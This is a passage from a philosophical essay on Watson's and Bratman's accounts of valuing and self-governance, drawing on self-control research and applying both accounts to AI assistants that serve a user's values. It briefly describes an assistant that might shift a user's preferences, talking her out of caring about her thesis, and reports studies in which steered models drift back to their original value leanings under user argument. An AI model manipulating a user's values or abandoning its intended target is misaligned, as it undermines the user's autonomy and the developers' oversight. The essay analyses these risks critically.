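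Arpaly and Schroeder reject theories that restrict praise and blame to acts that come from a "real self", usually identified with reflective reason or higher-order volitions. They propose that the better an act's motives are integrated into a person's whole personality, the more praise or blame she deserves for it. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep desires and beliefs, whether it comes from reason or appetite. Huck's regard for Jim could be deep in this sense if it affects how he talks to him, worries about him and looks after him during their weeks on the river. His belief in the rights of slaveholders might be something he has picked up in town and rarely acts on.

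Because integration comes in degrees, the view deals easily with out-of-character acts. A generous man's one mean act reflects less on him than the same act would on a miser. The view deals less well with deep conflict, which makes both sides less integrated. Suppose Frankfurt's unwilling addict has wanted the drug for twenty years and has wanted to stop for nearly as long. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the wish to stop belongs more to his whole self because it fits with his love for his children and his pride in his work. That seems plausible for many addicts. But an addict who has lost his family and his job may have few such attachments left, and he could still sensibly complain that the craving is not his own.

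It is also unclear how deep Huck's regard for Jim is. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final chapters, doesn't support the lessons Arpaly draws from it. In those chapters, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer while Tom turns Jim's rescue into a long and dangerous game. Philosophers can answer that their Huck is an imaginary case based on the novel, but then they have to stipulate the depth of his feelings.

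Our sympathy with Huck may also mislead us. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, describe evidence that people tend to attribute acts they think are good to a person's true self, and acts they think are bad to something outside it. We may therefore call Huck's kindness his own partly because we approve of it.

Rudy-Hiller imagines a Huck with the same psychology who overcomes his deep resistance and turns Jim in, as his conscience demands. Another example is a young admirer of Ayn Rand who believes that selfishness is a virtue but is habitually generous. One day she musters the willpower to live up to her philosophy and scornfully refuses to volunteer for a local charity. Both seem blameworthy, although they act against their deepest cares. Rudy-Hiller concludes that people can be responsible for acts that don't express their real selves. Since Arpaly and Schroeder think blame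 comes in degrees, they could reply that the young woman is to blame, but less than a thoroughly selfish person would be.

Whether someone deserves praise for acting on a motive is also a separate question from whether the motive is truly their own. Harman imagines Trudy, who gives Annabelle an unwanted cookie to make her happy, but who would do anything to make Annabelle happy, even hurt other people. Trudy's devotion might be as deep and free of conflict as any motive could be, but she hardly deserves praise for acting on it. So even if Huck deserves praise for protecting Jim, we still need to ask whether he acted from his own standpoint.

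This distinction helps Watson answer Sarah Buss, who objected that theories like his conflate autonomous agency with agency in general, lead to a regress and misclassify which actions are autonomous. Mitchell-Yellin argues that Watson's theory avoids all three objections and may be compatible with Buss's own account of accountability. Huck's case seems to support the last objection. But Franklin notes that Buss defines autonomy by its connection with praise and blame. Roughly, if someone can appreciate moral requirements and has a fair chance to see what is at stake, she acts autonomously when she would deserve blame for a wrong act and praise for an admirable one. By this definition, Huck acts autonomously whether he protects Jim or betrays him. Watson can accept that Huck is accountable in both cases and still ask whether he governs himself in either.

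Watson's most plausible answer is that neither does so fully. He could class Huck's guilt with the attitudes that upbringing leaves behind, but Huck also sincerely believes what he learned. Huck is then divided but does something admirable, which doesn't seem a serious problem for Watson, because autonomy isn't the only thing worth admiring in people. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* offers a more generous answer. It holds that a person is autonomous when her actions flow from her substantive commitments, not because she follows some procedure of rational reflection, and that care connects her passing desires with what she values. If Huck's care for Jim does this, he acts autonomously in protecting Jim even though he can't defend doing so.

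Bratman's view applies better to a later episode in the novel. Huck writes a letter to tell Jim's owner where Jim is, remembers their journey together, and tears the letter up. He decides to help Jim escape, although he expects to go to hell for it. He still thinks that helping Jim is wrong, but he has settled how he will treat him from now on, and this decision plausibly represents where Huck stands. Watson could reply that Huck may judge helping Jim morally wrong without judging it the worse option all things considered, since people can value friendship as well as obedience to morality. That reply is fair, but nothing in the episode requires Huck to have ranked the two.

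Huck makes no such decision in the earlier episode, so Bratman needs something else. He allows that some attitudes other than intentions, which he calls "quasi-policies", can have authority. Franklin's example is an ideal of citizenship, which leads a person to give weight to desires that promote it and to discount those that violate it. Huck might have an ideal of friendship that works the same way. But if he has never reflected on this ideal, it is hard to distinguish from the deep motives that Arpaly and Schroeder describe.

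### Policies that deserve to be broken

People can also act well by breaking their policies. Ines is a runner whose policy is to ignore pain when she decides whether to train. One morning her shin hurts from a stress fracture she doesn't know about. She stays in bed and despises herself for it.

Ines's policy has the same form as Ruth's policy of giving no weight to revenge, which deserves none. But the consideration Ines excludes deserves a great deal of weight. Bratman's conditions don't distinguish between the two policies, because each woman may be satisfied with hers.

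Bratman can accept this result. His conditions determine which policies speak for a person, not which are good for her, so Ines's regime may be both harmful and her own. This seems right, because a friend who told Ines that she couldn't really mean to be so hard on herself would be underestimating her. The friend should instead try to convince her that the regime is a bad idea. Harman endorses Arpaly's comparison of self-control with money, which helps good and bad people alike to attain their goals, and the same could be said of policies.

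The regime is more troubling if it prevents Ines from reviewing it. Her pain is the best evidence that she should change her policy, but if she also ignores pain when deciding whether to keep it, she will never find a reason to stop. Ruth, by contrast, can review her policy using everything she knows about Owen and revenge. Since autonomy requires competence as well as authenticity, one could say that Ines's policy is authentically hers but that she is not fully autonomous in keeping it. Bratman's account would then also have to require that a person can still recognise evidence against her policies.

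Where a policy came from seems to matter less. Suppose Nadia had a frightening car accident and resolved never to drive again. Years later, her neighbour goes into labour and Nadia drives her to hospital without stopping to think. Fear produced the resolution, but that doesn't make it a bad one or someone else's. If poor eyesight caused the accident, the resolution was sensible. Bratman's presumption in favour of following through doesn't apply if Nadia distrusts how she formed her resolution, but she may not, especially if she is still afraid.

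The requirement that a policy's content reveal its real function is more useful here. If Nadia tells herself that she has given up driving to save money, when the policy serves to keep her from being frightened, it doesn't speak for her. If she admits that she won't drive because she is afraid, the policy may speak for her. In that case, driving to the hospital is good for her neighbour and perhaps for Nadia, but it goes against a policy of her own.

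Other policies outlast their purpose. Marek began keeping his Sundays free when his mother was ill, in case she needed him. She has recovered, but he has never reconsidered the rule. One Sunday he goes sailing and feels vaguely guilty. He has broken his rule but not the larger plan to look after his mother, which gave the rule its point. Bratman can say that the larger plan represents Marek better, and that keeping the rule for its own sake would be policy worship. The third variant of Dana's case is different because she has lost faith in the thesis itself, so she has no larger plan to finish it.

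People may find it hard to tell whether one of their own rules still has any support of this kind. Rudy-Hiller mentions someone who has strictly kept a kosher diet since childhood and suddenly realises that it means nothing to her. He borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. In Rudy-Hiller's version, a person accepts a norm if it moves her because of something she cares about, and is in its grip if it moves her only through habit, social pressure or the like. If Marek is in the grip of his rule, he no longer has a policy in Bratman's sense, only a habit that looks like one. Yet he might sincerely have called it his policy until the day he went sailing.

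Emily planned to finish her doctorate and judged that she should. She dropped the plan on an impulse, with no other career in mind, so it seems that no policy of hers supported leaving. Bratman allows that an old project may collapse before a new one replaces it. If Emily was already arriving late, putting off experiments and no longer thinking about what to do next, her plan had largely stopped organising her life before she quit. Bratman could then deny that the plan still represented where she stood, without claiming that she was governing herself over time when she left.

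This is a reasonable description of Emily, but Bratman can't apply it every time a plan stops guiding someone. Dana's rule about weekday evenings doesn't guide her while she is on her way to the concert, but it may guide her again on Thursday. Emily never went back to chemistry, but she could not have known that on the day she quit.

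## What studies show about desires, commitments and ascribed values

Emily, Clara and Dana are invented, so a philosopher can stipulate what each of them judges best, what she has planned and how long her feelings have lasted, but we have to find these things out about real people. Psychologists and economists rarely set out to test Watson's or Bratman's theory, but they have measured some of the things the two theories are about. Their results suggest that it is hard to infer someone's values or policies from her behaviour.

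### How often people give in

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave smartphones to people in and around the German city of Würzburg and obtained usable data from 205 of them. About three-quarters were students, and the average age was 25. Seven times a day for a week, the researchers used the phones to ask whether participants had a desire at that moment or had had one in the past half hour. Those who had rated how strong the desire was and how much it conflicted with other goals, and reported whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. This method, called experience sampling, relies much less on memory than a questionnaire at the end of the week would.

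The participants reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink. They rated 47 per cent of these as conflicting at least mildly with another goal, and 9 per cent as highly conflicting. They tried to resist 42 per cent of the desires. They acted on 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist, compared with 70 per cent of the rest.

The 17 per cent may be slightly too low, since some people could have given in after they answered. It is also an average over very different desires. *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012) breaks down the same data by type of desire. People acted on 42 per cent of the desires to use media that they tried to resist, and they also found the desire to work hard to resist. Someone who has promised her family a free weekend, for example, may struggle to leave an unfinished report alone. So when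 a desire to work conflicts with a desire for pleasure, we can't assume that the desire for pleasure is the temptation.

Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, used much the same method with 236 people. About 40 per cent of the desires participants reported conflicted with a goal, which is close to the earlier figure, but participants acted on 56 per cent of the conflicting ones. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 17 per cent, which is the share of desires that people acted on after trying to resist, because the 56 per cent covers all conflicting desires, whether or not people had tried to resist them.

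Dück and colleagues count every act on a desire that conflicts with a goal as a failure of self-control. But suppose a father leaves work early for his daughter's school play, even though this conflicts with a professional goal. He may well judge that going to the play is the best thing to do. If he does, then on Watson's view he acts freely.

Neither study measured what participants judged best, all things considered, so neither can show how often people act unfreely in Watson's sense. For the same reason, the studies can't distinguish someone who gives in while still thinking that she shouldn't from someone like Clara, whose judgment shifts. Neither study recorded whether participants had a policy about the desire, so they also can't show how often people break their policies.

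The Würzburg figures are more useful for assessing people's claims that they can't resist a desire. Watson's unfree agent is unable to do what she values most, but often we have only her word for that. Participants gave 6 per cent of their desires the highest strength rating, labelled "irresistible". Hofmann and colleagues estimate that people who tried to resist such a desire acted on it only about 26 per cent of the time. Lack of opportunity probably explains some of this, since people also failed to act on 30 per cent of the desires they didn't resist. But calling a desire irresistible is still poor evidence that one can't resist it. Neither study was about people with severe addictions, so this may not apply to them.

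Many everyday conflicts don't involve a temptation. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* also counted occasions when people had trouble starting something or keeping at it. Of 41,461 reports, 17.6 per cent described trouble getting started, most often with studying, 9.2 per cent described trouble persisting, and 7.1 per cent described a temptation. Dana's usual problem on a weekday evening may be that she can't bring herself to open the file, rather than that a concert tempts her away. In that case there may be no particular desire for her to disown. She has too little motivation to do what she values, which Watson's two systems describe more naturally than Frankfurt's hierarchy does.

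People with good self-control don't seem to be especially good at resisting temptation. In a Würzburg study, those who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported weaker desires, less conflict and fewer attempts to resist. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026) pooled four similar datasets covering 559 people and again found weaker conflict among those with high self-control. These people were also more ready to act on desires that didn't conflict with anything, but this result was not statistically significant in the two datasets that the researchers had not already used to explore the idea.

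Bratman could see some support here, because a person who decides in advance which evenings are for work should face fewer conflicts when the evening comes. But Wenzel and colleagues could not tell whether people avoided conflicts by planning or merely had good habits. These people may also have wanted what they valued to begin with, which Watson would describe as harmony between the two systems and which requires no policies.

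### Whether a choice made in advance shows where a person stands

Bratman thinks that an earlier decision can sometimes represent where a person stands better than her current preference does. Economists commonly compare the two by asking people to choose in advance and then letting them choose again when the time comes.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, did this with tedious work. According to the 2013 working-paper version, they recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment. Participants transcribed rows of blurry Greek letters and played short games of Tetris, with each task taking a little under a minute. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, when some of the work was due that day, they divided the tasks again. The experimenters put only one of these decisions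 into effect. Everyone who completed the experiment received $100 at the end, so participants were deciding only when to work.

On average, participants assigned about 9 per cent more work to the earlier date when they chose a week ahead than when they chose on the day. Someone who first chose 25 tasks for that date would, on the day, cut them to about 23 and leave more for the following week. This is a modest reversal of the same kind as Clara's at dinner. When participants divided money between dates, the researchers found almost no reversal.

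Later in the experiment, participants could make it more likely that one of their earlier decisions would take effect instead of a later one. When this cost nothing, 59 per cent chose it, and they tended to be the people who had put work off. They apparently knew that they would want to postpone the work, and sided with their earlier choice. Their preference was not very strong, since few wanted the option once it had a price. They also made this choice in advance. People who don't yet have to do the work would naturally prefer the decision they make at a distance, and we don't know which they would have preferred on the day.

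Two features of the experiment, which was not designed to study intentions, make it a poor test of Bratman's theory. Participants did not see their earlier division of the work when they made the later one, and they knew the earlier one might never take effect. They stated a preference each time but may not have formed any intention about the work, so the results show that preferences shift as work approaches without showing that anyone abandoned a plan.

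The uncertainty about which decision would count may also have hidden part of the shift. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. Reddinger found far more present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, when a choice was certain to take effect.

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, studied the question outside the laboratory. They ran two home grocery delivery programmes in food deserts, areas where healthy food is hard to buy. *Sadoff, Samek, and Sprenger (2015) on Food* (2016), an outline of an early draft, describes one of the programmes. More than 200 customers had $10 a week to spend on ten items from a list of twenty, half of them healthy. The customers, who did not know they were in an experiment, chose their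 items before delivery and could later revise their choices.

Customers' advance choices often differed from their immediate ones. When Sadoff and colleagues offered them the chance to commit to their advance choices, around half accepted. But those whose choices changed more were less likely to accept, the opposite of what happened in Berkeley.

Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with larger self-control problems are less likely to be aware of them. Alternatively, some of these customers may have been content to change their minds. A shopper who likes to decide what to eat when the food is in front of her has made no commitment to break. To apply Watson's view, we would have to know whether she thought on reflection that the second choice was a mistake, and to apply Bratman's, whether the first choice belonged to a policy about how she eats.

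The researchers assessed people's welfare by their advance choices, by their immediate choices, and by the choices that were unambiguous because the timing made no difference. They did not assume that the advance choice was the true one. This seems right, because if someone chooses differently on two occasions, we can't tell from that which choice speaks for her.

*Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (2024) reports a similar pattern of commitment among diners at a college canteen. Those who already exercised self-control took up a commitment device as soon as they could, and those who declined it were present-biased. Over 3,666 choices, however, diners showed no inconsistency in their meals as a whole, because they balanced healthier dishes against less healthy ones. Someone who swaps her salad for chips may also skip pudding. If her policy is about how healthily she eats overall,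 she has kept to it, although an observer who saw only the swap would think she had given in to temptation.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) report the most puzzling results in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, a study of exercise. They offered people contracts that penalised them if they went to the gym less often than a set target. The contracts had no financial upside, so the only obvious reason to accept one was to make oneself go. Many of the 1,248 participants accepted, and the contracts increased attendance. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often.

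A person could have a good reason to accept either contract. She might want to get fit, or she might want to stop using the gym as an excuse to avoid her thesis. A policy that would lead her to accept both is much harder to think of. Carrera and colleagues found that mistaken beliefs and noise in how people valued the contracts affected take-up, and some participants may have agreed only because someone asked them. Accepting a contract had little connection with how inconsistent people were over time, or thought they were. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency.

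This is a problem for anyone who treats signing up as proof of a policy. Bratman doesn't have to, because signing up once doesn't show that a person has a policy that organises what she does. Packing her gym bag the night before and turning down invitations that clash with her class would be better evidence. Watson can make a similar point, since signing up doesn't show that she would defend the contract in a cool moment.

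The studies also differ on who wants to be bound. In Berkeley it was mainly people who put work off, in the food studies it was mainly people who were already consistent, and at the gym there was little relation either way. The tasks and commitments differed, so these results need not conflict, but they mean that wanting to be bound is not a reliable sign of either a weak will or a firm purpose.

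### Whether an observer can tell what someone values

A friend might hope to do better than an economist, because she can consider what a person says, does and feels together. But her own moral views may influence the result.

In a study published in 2009, Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder asked people about characters whose feelings and convictions conflict. In one story, George lives in a racist society and believes he ought to favour his own race, but he feels guilty when he harms people of other races. He sometimes acts on this guilt and wishes he could get rid of it. In a matching story, George believes in racial equality but feels drawn towards favouring his own race. Readers were more willing to say that George valued racial equality in the first story than that he valued favouring his own race in the second.

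The first story is especially useful because Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman would probably agree that George does not value racial equality. He does not want his sympathy for people of other races to move him, in a calm moment he would defend favouring his own race, and he presumably has no policy of counting his sympathy as a reason. Readers who said that he does value racial equality were not applying any of the three theories.

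Knobe and Roedder concluded that moral goodness is part of the ordinary concept of valuing, so people are more willing to say that someone values a thing if they think it is good. Chad Gonnerman tested this by asking people what such characters desired and what the characters believed to be right. He argued from the answers that the pattern may come from general biases in how we judge other people's mental states, rather than from the concept of valuing. Another explanation is that we interpret people charitably. When someone's attitudes conflict, we try to make sense of him by assuming he has whatever background attitudes would make him as decent and reasonable as possible. If George had those attitudes, he really would value equality.

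If Knobe and Roedder are right, readers who say that George values equality are using the word correctly, and Watson and Bratman are using it in a more technical sense. If Gonnerman is right, the readers may have misjudged George. Watson and Bratman could accept either result, because both wanted to know which attitudes represent a person's own point of view, and they could give those attitudes another name.

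Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found a similar pattern in judgments about the "true self", or who a person is deep down. Observers tended to see behaviour they approved of as coming from the true self, as we may do with Huck, and their answers varied with their own moral values. In one case, a man was torn between his attraction to other men and his belief that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to see the attraction as part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way.

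This is a bigger problem for observers than George's case, because liberals and conservatives were judging the same conflict. If the man's stance is a fact about his own psychology, they can't both be right. This should also make us more careful with the philosophers' examples. How readily a reader agrees that Watson's man is estranged from the sexual desires he blames on the devil may depend on what she thinks of sex. Similarly, most readers of Frankfurt think the unwilling addict would be better off without the drug, which may be partly why his wish to stop seems to be the one that is really his.

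In five experiments using materials from earlier studies, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) traced several such judgments to the belief that people are good deep down. The judgments concerned what a person values, whether she is happy, whether she has shown weakness of will, and whether she deserves praise or blame. The result about weakness of will matters most for cases like Dana's. Two friends could agree about everything Dana said and did that week and still judge her trip to the concert differently. A friend who admires scholarship may say that she weakened, while one who thinks she works too hard may say that she finally did what she really wanted.

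How people ascribe values does not settle what valuing is. Lewis and Scheffler, like Watson and Bratman, asked what it is to value something, and one of their theories could be true even if people are poor judges of what others value. The experiments also don't measure how often observers are wrong, because nobody can check what an invented character values. Participants knew the characters only from short descriptions. Someone who has known Dana for years has seen what she regrets and what she goes back to, and could use that to correct a first impression. That person could also ask whether they would say the same about Dana if the thesis and the concert changed places.

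## A user's values as an assistant's target

An AI assistant that keeps Dana's diary and answers her messages might learn her habits well. Suppose its designers accept Watson's view and make her values the assistant's target, meaning the feature of her psychology that it tries to serve.

The designers would have to distinguish what Dana asks for from what she values. They would also need to rank her values, because Watson's valuational system produces judgments about what to do and not just a list of good things. And they would need a rule for when her request conflicts with her values, as when she asks for a concert ticket while thinking she should stay in and work.

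An assistant can't work out a user's values from her choices alone. If Dana asked for help with going out on 30 of the last 40 weekday evenings, a system that learns from choices will infer that she prefers going out. On Watson's view, those choices reveal her motivational system, but she may have thought on all 40 evenings that she should be working. Developers commonly train assistants towards the answers that people prefer when comparing them, and this method has a similar weakness. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preference data mix people's values with their impulse purchases, addictions and passing fads. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure.

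Written principles don't solve the problem, because they can be interpreted in too many ways. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. A principle such as "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. They think developers need a more definite account of what a value is, though not of which values people should have.

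### Values as things people attend to

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed such an account in 2024. Edelman and colleagues say that people making a meaningful choice follow "attentional policies", meaning they look for certain things in their options. A value is a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that matters to her for more than its usefulness. Acquiring wealth doesn't normally count, since people want wealth for what they can do with it.

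To discover these criteria, Klingefjord and his colleagues had a language model interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted it to tell her not to have one, citing the Bible. On reflection, they attended to whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience, and whether she could connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. These criteria are more useful to an assistant than the original verdict, because they also apply to other hard decisions and people who disagree about abortion might share them.

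Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in a given situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph" and used it to find the values that participants collectively thought wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is a high share for such a divisive subject. But the graph was meant to guide a model that serves everybody, so it would not show how Dana ranks her thesis and her music.

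Edelman and colleagues credit Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang for the interview method, but attentional policies also resemble parts of both Watson's and Bratman's views. The criteria belong to a person's idea of living well, and she finds them by reflecting, as in Watson's theory. They are also policies about what to consider when deciding, as in Bratman's. But an assistant can't settle a conflict from these policies alone. It might learn that Dana looks for original ideas in her research and for the chance to lose herself in music, and still not know which matters more to her on Wednesday. Watson's theory would add a ranking, and Bratman's would add the weight she has decided to give each.

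Edelman and colleagues hope that developers will use such methods to build "value-stewardship agents". When a user says that she wants to live healthily, such an assistant would ask what she cares about in health, and might find that she wants to enjoy being active more than she wants better test results. They warn that serving only the wishes people express reinforces impulses that users may later reject, and that an assistant guessing at someone's "true" values may project arbitrary ones onto her behaviour. They describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, and consider it an open question whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an assistant.

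### Values that change during the conversation

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested whether a reflective conversation helps a model learn one person's values. Their 21 participants watched a computer game in which a blue agent and three grey ones each owned one of four apple orchards, and judged whether the blue agent was behaving respectfully. The system grouped recordings of the game and showed each participant a typical recording from each group. After she commented on them, a language model suggested which features seemed to be guiding her judgments and which others she might consider. She then explained why each feature did or didn't matter to her.

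Next, the system asked her about the recording it was least sure how to classify. It measured its uncertainty as 1 minus the gap between the probabilities it gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful". A recording with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second. The language model then used the whole conversation to classify new recordings as she would.

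Participants meant very different things by respect. One cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others used seven features each. The system matched participants' labels with 68 per cent accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50. A version without the reflective conversation scored 59. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when someone was bound to be harmed, and the system scored 65 per cent with the conversation and 53 without it. But small neural networks trained on 30 labelled examples from each person reached 79 per cent in that study, so conversation is not always the best way to learn someone's judgments.

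Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and current models would presumably score higher, so the gain from reflection is more informative than the scores. But part of that gain may have come from the system influencing the participants' judgments. Participants labelled the test recordings after the conversation, and at least five of them had revised their idea of respect in response to the system's suggestions.

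Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think influence of this kind is unavoidable because people form many of their preferences by interacting with the systems that are supposed to serve them. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They cite Frankfurt for the identity layer, which contains higher-order preferences about which motives should govern action. That layer also includes the plans and intentions central to Bratman's account, while the values central to Watson's are in a separate layer.

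Kanwal and Tran propose that an assistant should keep the conflict between layers below a set limit, but they don't say which layer has authority when they conflict. This requirement alone is too easy to meet, because the assistant could reduce Dana's inner conflict by talking her out of caring about her thesis.

They add a condition of reflective endorsement, which they write roughly as

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

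Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T, and D is how dissatisfied she would be on looking back. D must not exceed the limit ε. This condition counts against an assistant that books a week of concerts which Dana regrets by Sunday. But if the assistant has talked her out of her thesis by then, she won't regret the concerts, and the assistant will meet the condition.

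So Kanwal and Tran also limit how far an assistant may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. Suppose Dana's commitment to her thesis would have slipped from 8 to 7 out of 10 over a term with an assistant that interfered very little, but slips to 3 with her actual assistant. Her assistant has made a difference of 4 points. They cap both the difference at any one time and the total over the whole period.

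This is a useful addition to Watson's view, which would accept Dana's new values as hers if she could calmly defend them, no matter how she acquired them. But it is only a framework, and developers would have to choose the limits and the baseline for comparison. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their preferences already involve something harmful, such as an addiction.

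A user's arguments can also shift the assistant away from its target. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one of two competing values, such as self-direction or security. Another model played a user who argued for the same value or the competing one over ten turns. When the steering and the user pulled in opposite directions, whichever matched the assistant's original leaning usually prevailed. Steering that seemed to work early on often faded or reversed.

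All three models leaned towards self-direction over security before anyone steered them. Suppose a user tells her assistant that she values security and later argues for leaving her job to travel. An assistant built on one of these models might start by reminding her about her savings and end by encouraging her to go. The users were simulated and the models were much weaker than today's best, but a developer could not rule out the problem by checking only an assistant's first reply.

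### An adviser that shares the user's reasons

Even if an assistant represented someone's values accurately, they might not want it to act on them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas and chose which adviser they would want to ask. In one dilemma, the user could go to her friend Maya's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. The table shows the advisers' replies to this dilemma for a participant who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement. It also shows how often participants chose each adviser across all eight dilemmas.

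| Adviser matched the participant's values in | Advice | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows care for Maya | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Going shows competence and helps her reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for Maya also means not overextending herself | 40% |

Participants preferred the adviser that used their own values to argue for the opposite decision. The adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons did no better, statistically, than the one that matched only their decision, so shared values alone do not explain the preference. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative defended in terms they accept.

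Another explanation is that the participant herself would sometimes have made the "opposite" decision. Park and colleagues inferred which decision a participant's values favoured from her questionnaire scores, and they acknowledge that she might not have chosen it. Someone can care more about friendship than achievement and still think she should prepare for tomorrow's presentation. In Watson's terms, her judgment about what to do depends on her factual beliefs as well as her values, and the questionnaire could not capture what she believed about Maya or the presentation.

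When participants then considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates, they no longer preferred the adviser that shared only their reasons. They rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent of choices about drafting a message to a friend, and 38 per cent of choices about letting an adviser act for them. Those who would let an adviser act divided their choices almost equally among the three, so sharing a person's values gave an adviser no clear advantage in that role.

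Participants who ranked one value far above its rival were especially reluctant to let an adviser write for them. The third of the sample with the strongest rankings rejected every adviser in 41 per cent of the drafting choices, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the weakest. An assistant may therefore find the clearest values in the people who least want its help. However, the result was exploratory, and the pattern was not significant for letting an adviser act.

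All the choices were hypothetical, and participants had to pick an adviser for the dilemmas but could decline one for the later tasks. They also didn't see how the advisers would handle those tasks. Participants were much more willing to consult an adviser than to let it decide for them, and this comparison is more reliable because Park and colleagues used the same six tasks for both.

### What developers ask of their assistants

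*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to help train them. It lists five things for Claude to consider when someone asks for help. The user's immediate desires are the "specific outcomes they want from this particular interaction". Their final goals are the "deeper motivations or objectives behind their immediate request". Background desiderata are standards the user may not mention, such as keeping to the programming language they are already using. Autonomy includes "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". For wellbeing, Claude is meant to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user".

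None of these is quite what Watson meant by a person's values. Dana's final goal in asking for a ticket is presumably to enjoy the evening, and her thesis has nothing to do with that request. Her long-term flourishing is closer to what he meant, but people can value things that do them no good, as some mountaineers value very dangerous climbs.

Askell and colleagues come closest to Watson's cool-moment test in a passage about depending on Claude, where they accept only the kinds of reliance that the user would approve of if she thought about them. A user may want some code written without wanting to learn how to write it herself, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve. They apply this condition to reliance, not to requests in general. They also warn Claude against making "too many of its own assumptions about what the user 'really' wants", and want it to ask when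 a request is genuinely ambiguous. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can say so, but it should try to fix it her way.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models to handle conflicts between the company's goals by following "a clearly defined chain of command". Ranking instructions by who gave them cannot decide between Dana's two messages, because she sent both. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, says that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". This involves "working to understand the user's goals", giving "critical feedback when appropriate", and not steering users with an agenda. An assistant could follow this guidance by reminding Dana of her thesis and then booking the ticket. The wording doesn't settle whether her own best decision is the one she makes on Wednesday or the one she would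 defend on reflection.

### The four versions of Dana's request

In the first variant, Dana still thinks she should spend the evening on her thesis, so her values give the assistant a clear target that conflicts with her request. That alone doesn't entitle the assistant to refuse. A friend who knew exactly what Dana valued would still have no right to cancel her ticket, because knowing her values doesn't give the friend the authority to decide for her.

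Refusing would also achieve little by Watson's standards. If Dana stays at home only because she couldn't get a ticket, her strongest desire still conflicts with her judgment. A reminder might help her act on her judgment. The assistant could mention that her chapter is due on Friday, and book the ticket if she still asks for it.

The target is unstable in the second variant, where Dana judges on Wednesday that the concert is better, as she did before past evenings out that she regretted. If the assistant equates her values with her latest judgment, its target will switch to the concert on Wednesday and perhaps back to the thesis on Thursday. If it discounts any judgment that conflicts with an earlier one, it may miss a real change of mind. Kanwal and Tran's condition would favour the thesis if Dana is going to regret the concert, but the assistant would have to predict her regret. It may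 have good evidence. If it booked eleven similar evenings and she regretted nine of them the next morning, it can tell her that and let her decide.

Dana's values are most informative in the third variant, where she gave her instruction eight months ago and no longer sees the point of the thesis. An assistant that had only the instruction might remind her of her work whenever she made plans. If it also had information about her current values, it could recognize that the reminders no longer served her. To learn those values, it could ask a question like those Klingefjord and his colleagues used, such as what would make an evening on the thesis worthwhile. It would need to take her answer seriously, because people tend to assume that others hold values they themselves approve of, and a model trained on human judgments might be slow to conclude that a student has stopped valuing her research.

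In the fourth variant, Dana thinks her thesis and her music are equally worthwhile, and asking her more about her values would only confirm this. Her values therefore give the assistant no reason to prefer either way of spending the evening. If the assistant served only her values, it would book the ticket without mentioning that she had made a rule to settle this choice.

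## A user's plans and policies as an assistant's target

An assistant that serves Dana's plans and policies as well as her values has a reason to mention the rule she made for choosing between her thesis and her music. Computer scientists have been building the kind of planning Bratman describes into software since the 1980s.

### Programs that plan

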